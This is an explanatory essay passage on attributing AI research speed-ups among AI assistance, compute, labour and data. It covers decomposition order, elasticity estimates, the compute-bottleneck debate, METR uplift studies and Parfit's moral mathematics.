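
The difficulty appears in many fields because the same piece of algebra underlies their methods. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces it through evolutionary biology, economics, demography and the training of neural networks. If z is the product of b and x, and a prime marks the new value, then

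Δz = b × Δx + x′ × Δb

The first term holds b at its old value, while the second holds x at its new value. Swapping b and x gives an equally exact equation that divides the gain differently. In the earlier example, a lab triples the efficiency of its methods and doubles its training compute, raising effective compute from 1 to 6. If b is efficiency and x is training compute, compute accounts for 1 of the 5 units gained and efficiency for 4, or 80 percent. If b is training compute and x is efficiency, compute accounts for 3 units and efficiency for 2, or 40 percent.

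Economists use the equation to study wage gaps between two groups. One term measures how much of the gap comes from differences in characteristics such as education, valued at the first group's rates of pay. The other measures how much comes from differences in how the groups are paid for those characteristics, at the second group's levels of education. Economists looking for discrimination usually focus on the second term. Ronald Fisher used the same algebra in 1930 to isolate natural selection, and biologists who follow him focus on the first term.

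Frank treats the equation itself as only a description of a change. It gains a causal meaning when someone interprets the terms as effects and chooses what to hold fixed for comparison. In the running example, adding AI first measures its effect with the lab's old compute, while adding it last measures its effect with the new compute. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a regulator can't choose between them using the algebra alone.

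### Taking the order from history

One could reply that the inputs arrived in some order, so we should use that one. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* cites Biewen's argument for keeping the interaction separate whenever the sequence of changes is unknown, which suggests that a known sequence might settle how to divide the gain. If a lab doubled its compute in January and gave its researchers AI in July, AI came last and would get 85 percent.

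However, labs rarely change one input at a time. They install chips in batches and adopt better models as they appear, so labour and compute rise together. We can still credit each input at each moment with its marginal product times its increase, then add up the credits. But the shares then depend on the path the two inputs took between their starting and ending levels.

Suppose each input rises by a fixed amount every month, so that halfway through the year labour is 4.5 and compute is 1.5. AI's share of the gain is 52 percent. If instead each input grows at a constant rate, about 19 percent a month for labour and 6 percent for compute, AI's share rises to 58 percent, because most of the increase in labour now comes late in the year, when more of the new compute is already in place. Other paths on which neither input falls can give AI any share from 35 to 85 percent.

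To assign shares by historical order, a regulator would therefore need a dated record of every increase in the inputs as well as a production function. Even a perfect record would not answer the main objection, that an input's timing does not measure its effect.

Two labs are now identical, with L = 8, K = 2 and growth of 3.2, but one bought its chips before it adopted AI and the other bought them afterwards. If either lost its AI, its growth would fall to 1.33. Yet dividing the gain in historical order credits AI with 85 percent of it in the first lab and 35 percent in the second. These shares correctly measure how much growth rose when each lab adopted AI, but they are a poor guide to how much the labs now depend on AI, which is the same in both.

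Historical order can also give the least credit to the input that led to the other increases. Suppose a lab adopts AI and its researchers then spend most of their time waiting for experiments, so the lab doubles its compute. Historical order gives AI, which came first, 35 percent of the gain. But if the lab would never have bought the chips without AI, growth would otherwise have stayed at 1, so the entire gain depended on AI. The chips are an induced input, meaning one that increased because another input became more productive.

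Induced inputs made a large difference in growth accounting. When technology improves, output rises, some of the extra output is invested, and the capital stock grows. Standard growth accounting credits that capital with its own contribution, even though better technology caused it. Hulten estimated that the residual, the growth not credited to any input, accounted for 34 percent of US output growth from 1948 to 1966. When he included the capital that technical change had induced, the share rose to 64 percent. The order of events alone could not have shown how much capital to reassign, because that depends on how much people would have invested anyway.

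Sometimes the inputs can't be added separately. AI agents need chips to run on, so a lab might be unable to raise research labour to 8 without first buying compute. Dietzenbacher and Los describe a similar case in *Structural Decomposition Analyses with Dependent Determinants*. An industry's purchases and its value added must together make up the whole value of its output, so one can't change while the other stays fixed. They first treat such determinants as a single one, then divide its effect. A lab could group agents with the chips they use, but this would change the list of inputs and therefore AI's share.

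### Small changes and Euler's theorem

Another reply is that the problem disappears when the changes are small. This is true of a single small change. If labour rises by ΔL and compute by ΔK, growth rises by approximately

F<sub>L</sub> × ΔL + F<sub>K</sub> × ΔK + F<sub>LK</sub> × ΔL × ΔK

where F<sub>L</sub> and F<sub>K</sub> are the marginal products and F<sub>LK</sub> is the cross effect. (The full expansion has other second-order terms, but each of those involves only one input.) The last term contains the product of two changes. If we halve both changes, the first two terms halve but the last falls to a quarter, so its part of the gain shrinks as the changes do. Mathematicians say that the split is exact to first order.

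If both inputs double from their starting point in the running example, the interaction is 33 percent of the gain, but if they rise by 10 percent, it is only 5 percent. If they rise by 1 percent, AI's share is 49.75 percent when AI is added first and 50.25 percent when it is added last, a difference too small to matter for a law.

Under constant returns to scale, Euler's theorem adds that the marginal products account for all of output:

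F = L × F<sub>L</sub> + K × F<sub>K</sub>

If a firm pays every unit of each input its marginal product, the payments add up to exactly what the firm produces. Dividing the total payment to each input by F gives two weights that sum to 1. A small percentage rise in growth is then a weighted average of the percentage rises in labour and compute. This is the growth accounting formula without a residual.

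At the start of the running example, both marginal products are 0.5, so labour and compute each account for half of the lab's growth of 1. At the end, labour's marginal product is 0.08 and compute's is 1.28. The theorem gives 8 × 0.08 + 2 × 1.28 = 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2, so labour's weight has fallen from 50 to 20 percent.

Euler's theorem divides payments, though this may look like the division of a whole that Lewontin thought absurd for bricks and mortar. The payment for each unit of labour equals what the last unit adds, which is little when labour is plentiful. If the lab lost all its research labour, growth would fall by 3.2, not by 0.64.

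Using the theorem to split the gain also gives a strange answer. Labour's part rises from 0.5 to 0.64, an increase of 0.14, which is 6 percent of the total gain. This is far below both of AI's shares in the running example, the lower of which is 35 percent, when AI is added first. The increase is small because AI multiplied research labour by eight, which made each unit of labour worth much less.

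The first-order formula also fails for a change this large. With the marginal products at the start, it predicts that adding 7 units of labour and 1 of compute raises growth by 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, almost twice the true gain, and it gives AI an 88 percent share. With the marginal products at the end, it predicts a gain of 0.56 + 1.28 = 1.84, which is too small, and gives AI 30 percent. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that ignoring the cross term can leave a large residual when changes are not tiny. It splits that term equally between the two variables, which removes the residual, but the equal split is a convention.

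A more careful version of the reply would divide the year into small steps, split the gain in each step and add up the results. Suppose labour and compute each rise by the same amount every month. AI's share for the year is 50 percent if we add it first within every month and 54 percent if we add it last. Weekly or daily steps would bring both figures closer to 52 percent. For a lab whose inputs grew at constant rates, AI's share would instead approach 58 percent as the steps got smaller. Smaller steps therefore reduce the effect of the order within each step, but the year's total still depends on how the inputs grew during the year.

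## How far the inputs to AI research are complements

How much AI's share changes with the order depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. The direct way to measure σ would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Without such experiments, researchers have inferred σ from company spending, expert judgement and other industries, and their estimates range from about 0 to more than 2.

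### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how far AI companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers. Their data have 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The CES production function implies that

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is experiment compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Their wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports.

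This equation gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second equation allows for the growth of the models themselves. If researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, each useful experiment needs more compute as those runs grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for, which is proportional to K/T, where T is training compute. The equation becomes

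ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

The two results differ because compute became cheaper, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, so compute appears to be a substitute for labour in the first equation. But they also devoted a growing share of their spending to compute even as experiments became more expensive, as one would expect if people could not easily replace the experiments.

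Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, and σ changed enormously. The second has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, which makes it hard to estimate how easily people can replace experiments.

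Both versions also assume that AI did no research work before 2025. They measure how well extra employees replaced compute, and AI that thinks faster or better than those employees might replace compute more easily.

The choice of equation greatly affects attribution. In the running example, if σ is 2.58, AI's share of the gain is 79 percent when AI is added first and 87 percent when it is added last, so the order barely matters. If σ is 0, the share is either 0 or 100 percent, depending on the order.

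### The compute-bottleneck debate

Economists and forecasters were already arguing about σ because it affects whether AI that improves its own software could set off an explosion of progress without new chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements in algorithms to make new ideas so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider that unlikely.

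Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that compute would probably stop such an explosion. Researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, so once AI supplies plenty of ideas, the supply of chips limits progress. Among the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it can't show whether they complement labour or replace it.

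Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it turned to American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval had found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. Epoch argued that an elasticity this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. It also pointed out that programmers have automated much of their own work for decades without a dramatic acceleration in science. But it called the evidence low-quality and did not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

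Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first calculated how fast research could go with unlimited labour and no new compute. In the CES formula, a σ below 1 makes the exponent ρ negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K at 1, growth can never exceed γ<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where γ is the weight on compute. If γ is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, this limit is 0.5<sup>−5</sup> = 32, so unlimited labour would make progress about 30 times as fast as it is now. The table gives growth, starting from 1, for several values of ρ with equal weights.

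| Exponent ρ | σ | 8 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.78 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.54 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 2.68 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.83 | 30 | No limit |

The exponent ρ is about −0.4 for manufacturing, which gives a limit of about 6. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits between about 2 and 100. He finds a limit below 10 implausible for AI research and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a company with abundant labour could stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones, run more of them at small scale and optimise every part of its software. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

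This conclusion rests on an intuition about the limit, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and the elasticity is calculated from that limit. The calculation is also sensitive to the weights. With an exponent of −0.2, the limit is 32 if compute has a weight of one half, but 7.6 if the weight is two thirds and 243 if it is one third. A limit of 30 can therefore imply quite different values of σ, depending on the weights.

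Davidson's case against the manufacturing figure is stronger. Such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because firms eventually find new ways to produce with the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

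Davidson also argues that efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments with the same chips. A sceptic could say that only near-frontier experiments matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second equation, and that their number is fixed. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter because they hold the number constant.

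Even on his view, compute may eventually limit progress. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The disagreement with Epoch AI is mostly about what happens after labour has grown enormously. With eight times the labour, the table's growth figures are 2.29 for an exponent of −0.4 and 2.83 for an exponent of 0. Errors in measuring growth could easily hide this difference.

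### What researchers at AI companies expected

In March 2024, Forethought put a version of this question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies, and it reported the interviews in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The five researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gave the company 900 times as much research labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate.

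They estimated that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

We can convert their range into elasticities with the same formula. With equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 doubles growth if σ is 0.5 and multiplies growth by 20 if σ is about 0.93. Labour and compute are therefore strong complements at the lower end of the range, but at the upper end σ is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. These elasticities also depend on the assumption of equal weights.

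The researchers disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could get from a fixed supply of compute. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI that found more of those could speed up progress considerably. Small experiments could help get around the compute shortage, because coding time often limits them more than compute does. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher's example was training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

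Forethought found these five people through its own contacts, and they are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Forethought thought they best represented researchers who expect fast progress. They were also imagining a fully automated company two years before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. Their answers are still useful because they are about AI research itself and a far larger change in labour than any in the spending data.

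### Methods that pay off only in large training runs

The researcher's point about small models also applies to the methods behind most past progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked which innovations had reduced the compute needed to train language models since 2012. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain by 2023 at 22,000-fold.

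The researchers first trained small models, changing one component at a time, such as the method for adjusting the model during training or for tracking the position of each word. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Moving from the older LSTM design to a modern Transformer with all the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The improvements partly substituted for one another, so even the credit for better algorithms can't be divided neatly among them.

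Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run. By contrast, the advantage of a modern Transformer over a 2017-style one was about the same at every size.

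The effect of a second innovation, the Chinchilla scaling rule, was calculated rather than tested directly. Developers had followed a rule, now called Kaplan scaling, that made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The Chinchilla rule corrected this imbalance, which wastes more compute in larger training runs.

When the study's estimates are extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, the move to the Transformer made training 352 times as efficient, and the Chinchilla correction made it another 3.7 times as efficient. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that the study could explain. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> computing operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

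This makes better methods and training compute complements even on a logarithmic scale. As mentioned earlier, the Transformer multiplies effective compute by 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and by 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A lab that adopts the Transformer and also increases its training runs 30-fold, from the smaller size to the larger, multiplies its effective compute by 26 × 30 = 780. The Transformer accounts for 28 percent of that gain in logarithms if we add it before the extra compute, and 49 percent if we add it after.

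The finding matters for AI assistance too. An AI researcher might invent a method whose benefits appear only after the company has bought much more compute. With little compute, the AI might not recognise the method as an improvement. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

However, the result depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the results must be extended by about five orders of magnitude to apply to the largest runs. The newsletter also notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale alone would not explain.

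### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Besides compute, some kinds of research work could be bottlenecks, because AI may speed up other kinds much more. Kwa (2026) examined what the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implies for its researchers' productivity. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and others at the evaluator METR disagree with it.

Suppose a researcher spends half of her time coding and half on everything else, and AI speeds up only the coding. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double her output, because the other work takes as long as before. If the two can partly replace each other, the limit is higher. With an elasticity of 0.5 between coding and other work, her output can rise to at most four times its original level. This elasticity concerns the parts of a researcher's job and is separate from σ, which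 relates all research labour to compute.

Fixed proportions can't explain Anthropic's figures. If a researcher starts out spending half of her time on coding and always needs code and her other work in the same ratio, she can never produce more than twice as much code. In the Cobb-Douglas case, she keeps spending half of her time on coding, writes eight times as much code, and becomes √8 ≈ 2.83 times as productive.

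METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains why the answer hardly changes for other elasticities. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers shift their time away from coding as it gets faster, so it takes a larger speed-up to produce eight times the code. But the extra code is also worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel. With an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to be about 23 times as fast, but the researcher would be only 2.75 times as productive.

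If the lab in the running example uses AI in this way, it gets an eightfold gain in code, but research labour rises from 1 to only 2.83 because AI does not speed up the rest of the work. If compute stays the same, growth rises from 1 to only 1.48 because researchers must still wait for experiments.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa discusses a trial in which developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.6. If half of Anthropic's lines were padding, true code output would have risen fourfold, research labour would have doubled, and growth with the old compute would be 1.33. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of a researcher's job, such as deciding which experiments to run.

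### When better experiments save compute

The choice of experiments can determine how much compute a lab needs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight AI research tasks include preparing training data, training language models and making models resist harmful prompts. To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, one AI proposed experiments and drew conclusions while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code.

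Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same AI coder and the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model reached that expert's final score in 20 hours of computing instead of 40, its compute multiplier was 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A lab with that multiplier would get the same experimental results in less than half the time on the same hardware.

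We could interpret this as better labour replacing compute. In the running example, where σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can replace at most half of the lab's compute without slowing growth, which limits the multiplier to 2. A multiplier of 2.3 is just above that limit, which suggests a σ above 0.5, although the confidence interval includes values well below the limit.

The result could also mean that AI raises the productivity of compute directly, as well as multiplying labour. Suppose AI raises labour to 8 and makes each experiment 2.3 times as fast. With the old chips, a step now takes 0.75 + 2.61 months, and growth rises to 3.57, compared with 1.78 when AI affects only labour. Doubling the chips as well would raise growth to 5.84. AI would then account for 53 percent of the gain if added first and 93 percent if added last. These shares are higher than before but still depend on the order,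 because better experimental design raises growth more in a lab with more chips.

The result may not carry over to a company's most important research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and they gave the models the research problem instead of asking them to find one. A single chip running for 40 hours can't show whether a method will work in a very large training run. The compute budget also left out the compute used by the model proposing the experiments. In a lab where chips are scarce, some of the compute saved would go to running the AI.

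The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The time models take to match an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than the quality of what they finally produce.

### Data as an input

There is much less evidence about data. None of these studies estimates how easily data can replace labour or compute, and researchers disagree even about how much improvements in data have contributed to past progress.

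Gundlach and colleagues estimated from earlier work, rather than their own experiments, that better data improved efficiency by at most about threefold, and they called the figure highly uncertain. One study they discuss claimed a tenfold gain for a carefully filtered dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Datasets are hard to compare because the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, depends on which text it has to predict.

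Epoch AI's newsletter attributes more of the gains to data. As evidence, it cites revenue of over $1 billion at Surge AI, which supplies training data, and the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Its writer and his colleagues once tried to separate gains in data efficiency from gains in parameter efficiency. Most of the progress appeared to come from data, but small changes to the statistical method sometimes reversed the result.

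Data probably complements training compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that better data may make models improve faster as training runs grow. If so, the gain from better data depends on how much training compute a lab has, as the gain from the Transformer did.

How far data and AI assistance are complements depends on the kind of data. AI can produce some data itself, such as in mathematics and code. In the Forethought interviews, one researcher suggested having many AI workers solve problems together and training the next model on their combined output. Another pointed to robotics and fusion control, where data must come from the physical world and collecting it would be extremely slow compared with AI's thinking. In those fields, AI may speed up the analysis but still have to wait for data.

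### Which elasticities remain possible

For labour and experiment compute, the evidence does not exclude any value of σ from 0 to well above 2. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are close to opposite ends of that range. Allowing for errors in their data raises the standard errors to 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, which gives 95 percent ranges of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and 0 to 0.7. Davidson's preferred range, 0.83 to 1, lies between the two.

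The interviews, the manufacturing estimate and Davidson's argument all suggest values between about 0.5 and 1. This is the most plausible range, but the three sources are not strong independent confirmation of it, because the interviews and Davidson's argument depend largely on researchers' intuitions and the manufacturing estimate comes from a very different activity. The table shows how AI's share in the running example varies over the wider range, assuming equal weights and that AI affects only labour.

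| σ | AI's share if added first | AI's share if added last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 85% |
| 0.71 | 49% | 86% |
| 0.83 | 55% | 86% |
| 1 | 61% | 86% |
| 2.58 | 79% | 87% |

Even if we knew that σ was between 0.5 and 1, AI's share when added first could be from 35 to 61 percent. σ may also change over time. A lab that has just adopted AI might still plan its experiments around what people can code and analyse, which would keep σ low. If it later learned to replace large experiments with many small, carefully chosen ones, σ would rise, and an estimate made in the first year could be wrong by the second.

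## Measuring AI's part by imagining it removed

The evidence on σ leaves AI's share of a gain wide open, but σ matters much less for a related question, which is how far growth would fall if the lab lost its AI. The removal measure is the growth a lab would lose if it gave up one input and kept the others. For AI assistance, this is

F(L₁, K₁) − F(L₀, K₁)

In the running example, giving up AI while keeping the new compute would reduce growth from 3.2 to 1.33. The lab would lose 1.87, or 85 percent of its gain of 2.2. Adding AI last gives the same figure, but this calculation doesn't depend on the lab's history.

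The measure suits decisions about keeping or losing an input. A government considering a ban on AI agents in research labs needs to know how much slower the labs would become, and so does a company planning for a long outage. With the example's inputs, removing AI would eliminate between 85 and 87 percent of the gain for every σ from 0.5 to 2.58, so the government wouldn't have to settle the argument about compute bottlenecks first.

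### Parts that add up to more than the gain

Doing the same calculation for compute reveals a problem. If the lab gave up its extra compute and kept AI, growth would fall from 3.2 to 1.78. That loss of 1.42 is 65 percent of the gain, and the losses for AI and compute add up to 150 percent of the gain.

The excess is the interaction term. Removing AI eliminates its solo effect A and the interaction I, and removing the extra compute eliminates its solo effect C and the same I. The two losses sum to A + C + 2I, but the whole gain is A + C + I, so the calculation counts the 1.09 units of joint growth twice. The overlap depends heavily on σ, even though AI's own figure doesn't. Under Cobb-Douglas, the losses sum to 125 percent of the gain. With fixed proportions, they sum to 200 percent, because removing either input would eliminate the whole gain.

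Scaling both figures down to sum to 100 percent would give AI 57 percent and compute 43. But none of the changes considered here would reduce the lab's gain by 57 percent, so the rescaled figure no longer measures how much of its gain the lab would lose without AI.

### Parts that add up to less

The opposite failure occurs when two inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose a lab keeps its compute at 1 but adds 7 units of research labour from AI agents and another 7 from new hires. Labour rises from 1 to 15, and growth rises from 1 to 1.875. If the lab then gave up the agents, it would still have 8 units of labour and growth of 1.78, a loss of 0.10, or 11 percent of the gain. Dismissing the new hires instead would reduce growth by the same amount. The two losses add up to only 22 percent of the gain, although the agents and the new hires together produced all of it.

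This is consistent with the earlier result that a gain splits cleanly between perfect substitutes. The agents and the staff are perfect substitutes as sources of labour, but extra labour brings diminishing returns when compute is fixed. Eight units already reduce the researchers' part of each step to three weeks, so the next seven can save only part of those three weeks.

In the extreme case, a lab subscribes to two coding assistants from different suppliers, and either one could do all the work. Cancelling one subscription would not reduce the lab's growth. By the removal measure, each assistant contributes nothing, and rescaling can't fix this because both figures are zero.

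### Parfit's rescue missions

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with people who do good together. Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984) argues against the share-of-the-total view, on which each member of a group produces an equal part of the group's result. In his first example, four people are ready to save a hundred miners by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. On the share-of-the-total view, the fifth person would save 100/5 = 20 lives by joining, which is more than ten. But the four don't need a fifth, so if that person joins them, ten people die needlessly.

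In the second case, only four people can reach the platform, and all four must stand on it to save the hundred. I am one of the four, and I could instead save fifty people elsewhere. My share of the hundred would be 25, so on this view I should save the fifty. But without me the hundred die, so I ought to join the other three.

Parfit's alternative is to compare what would follow if I acted with what would follow if I did something else, which is the removal measure applied to people. In the first case my joining saves nobody, and in the second it saves all one hundred. In the second case the same is true of each of the other three rescuers, so the four figures sum to 400 lives. Parfit doesn't see this as a problem, because each saves the hundred "not by himself, but with the help of the others". *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post that defends Parfit's position,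 notes that if two of three judges vote for a debater, she and both of those judges are each responsible for her victory in this sense.

The second mission has the same structure as four inputs used in fixed proportions, and the running example is a milder version of it. So 85 percent of the lab's gain depends on its AI, but that doesn't mean only the other 15 percent depends on compute. A manager who made that mistake might sell the new chips and lose 65 percent of the gain.

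Parfit's third case corresponds to the two coding assistants. Five people stand on the platform and together save a hundred lives, but four would be enough, so none of them makes a difference given what the others do. Parfit therefore considers sets of acts as well as single ones. Someone ought to do an act that benefits nobody by itself if it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. Similarly, if a regulator asked each supplier separately how much the lab would lose without its assistant, both could truthfully answer zero. But if both assistants were removed, with the lab's compute at 1 and its labour falling from 8 to 1, the lab would lose 0.78, its whole gain.

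Considering the two assistants as a set gives a figure for the pair but not for either one. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) also reports an objection by the philosopher Eggleston, who argues that Parfit's treatment of sets commits Parfit to accepting that mere participation can matter morally. This conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. Similarly, giving each assistant some credit would mean basing the credit on taking part, as the Shapley value does by averaging over the orders in which the assistants could be added. The credit would then no longer measure what the lab would lose without that assistant.

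### What takes the AI's place

Parfit also considers someone who can save either J's life or K's arm and knows that somebody else will save J. He concludes that this person should save K's arm, because J will live either way. How much a rescue achieves therefore depends on whether someone else would otherwise have carried it out.

A lab that lost its best model would probably not go back to working by hand. It might use last year's model or hire more people. The table shows the running example with three replacements. It assumes that the older model raises research labour to 4 and that the lab keeps its new compute.

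| What the lab uses instead | L | Growth | Growth lost | Loss as a percentage of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 85% |
| Twice the original staff | 2 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 55% |
| An older model | 4 | 2.67 | 0.53 | 24% |

A claim that AI accounts for 85 percent of the gain, or for 24 percent, is incomplete without specifying what would replace the AI. The relevant comparison would be the older model for a regulator deciding whether to block the release of one new model, and one of the other two rows for a ban on all AI assistance.

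The choice of baseline can also determine whether a lab ever crosses a threshold. Suppose three successive models each doubled labour, raising it from 1 to 8. With compute at 2, the first model raises growth from 1.33 to 2, the second to 2.67 and the third to 3.2, which are increases of 50, 33 and 20 percent. A rule that applies when AI at least doubles growth would never apply if the regulator compared each model with its predecessor. It would apply if the regulator compared growth with what it would be without AI, since the three models together multiply it by 2.4.

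### Comparing with no AI and with an older model

METR has tried both kinds of comparison. In its first study, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent).

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included no effect. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures an unreliable guide, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part. They did not want to do half of their work without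 AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. (The first study had paid $150, and the cut probably also put people off.)

Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR in surveys that they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks for which losing AI would matter most. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that the true speed-up among the missing developers and tasks could be much higher.

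Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent handled a task, and some had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

One of the remedies METR listed in February was to give everyone the same task. It piloted a version of this in November, as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

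In this design nobody has to work without AI, and nobody can hold back the tasks where AI helps most. But the result shows only what people would lose by going back to Opus 4.6. If the newer model raises labour to 8 in the running example, the older one would raise it to about 4.4. Going back would reduce the lab's growth by 0.44, or 20 percent of its gain. The study is also a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, and much research labour is harder to score.

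Multiplying the speed-ups from a series of such comparisons might give an estimate of the total speed-up over having no AI. If three successive models were each 1.8 times as fast as the one before, the last would be 5.8 times as fast as whatever preceded the first. This works only if the speed-ups apply to the same work, and someone would still have to compare the first model with no AI. METR's early-2025 study compared work with and without AI and found that AI slowed people down, though it involved different tasks and people.

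*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a fixed human baseline instead. Researchers would estimate how long each task would have taken a person in 2022 without AI, then time someone using the latest coding agent. The post estimates that testing a new model on 50 tasks would cost roughly $10,000. This would avoid the refusals, but the baseline would be an estimate, and fewer people each year could check it by doing the tasks without AI.

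### How long the lab has to adjust

Working with AI for a year or two changes how well people work without it. According to *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, an engineer working without AI today would be significantly slower than an engineer from before language models. Its example is a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 without AI.

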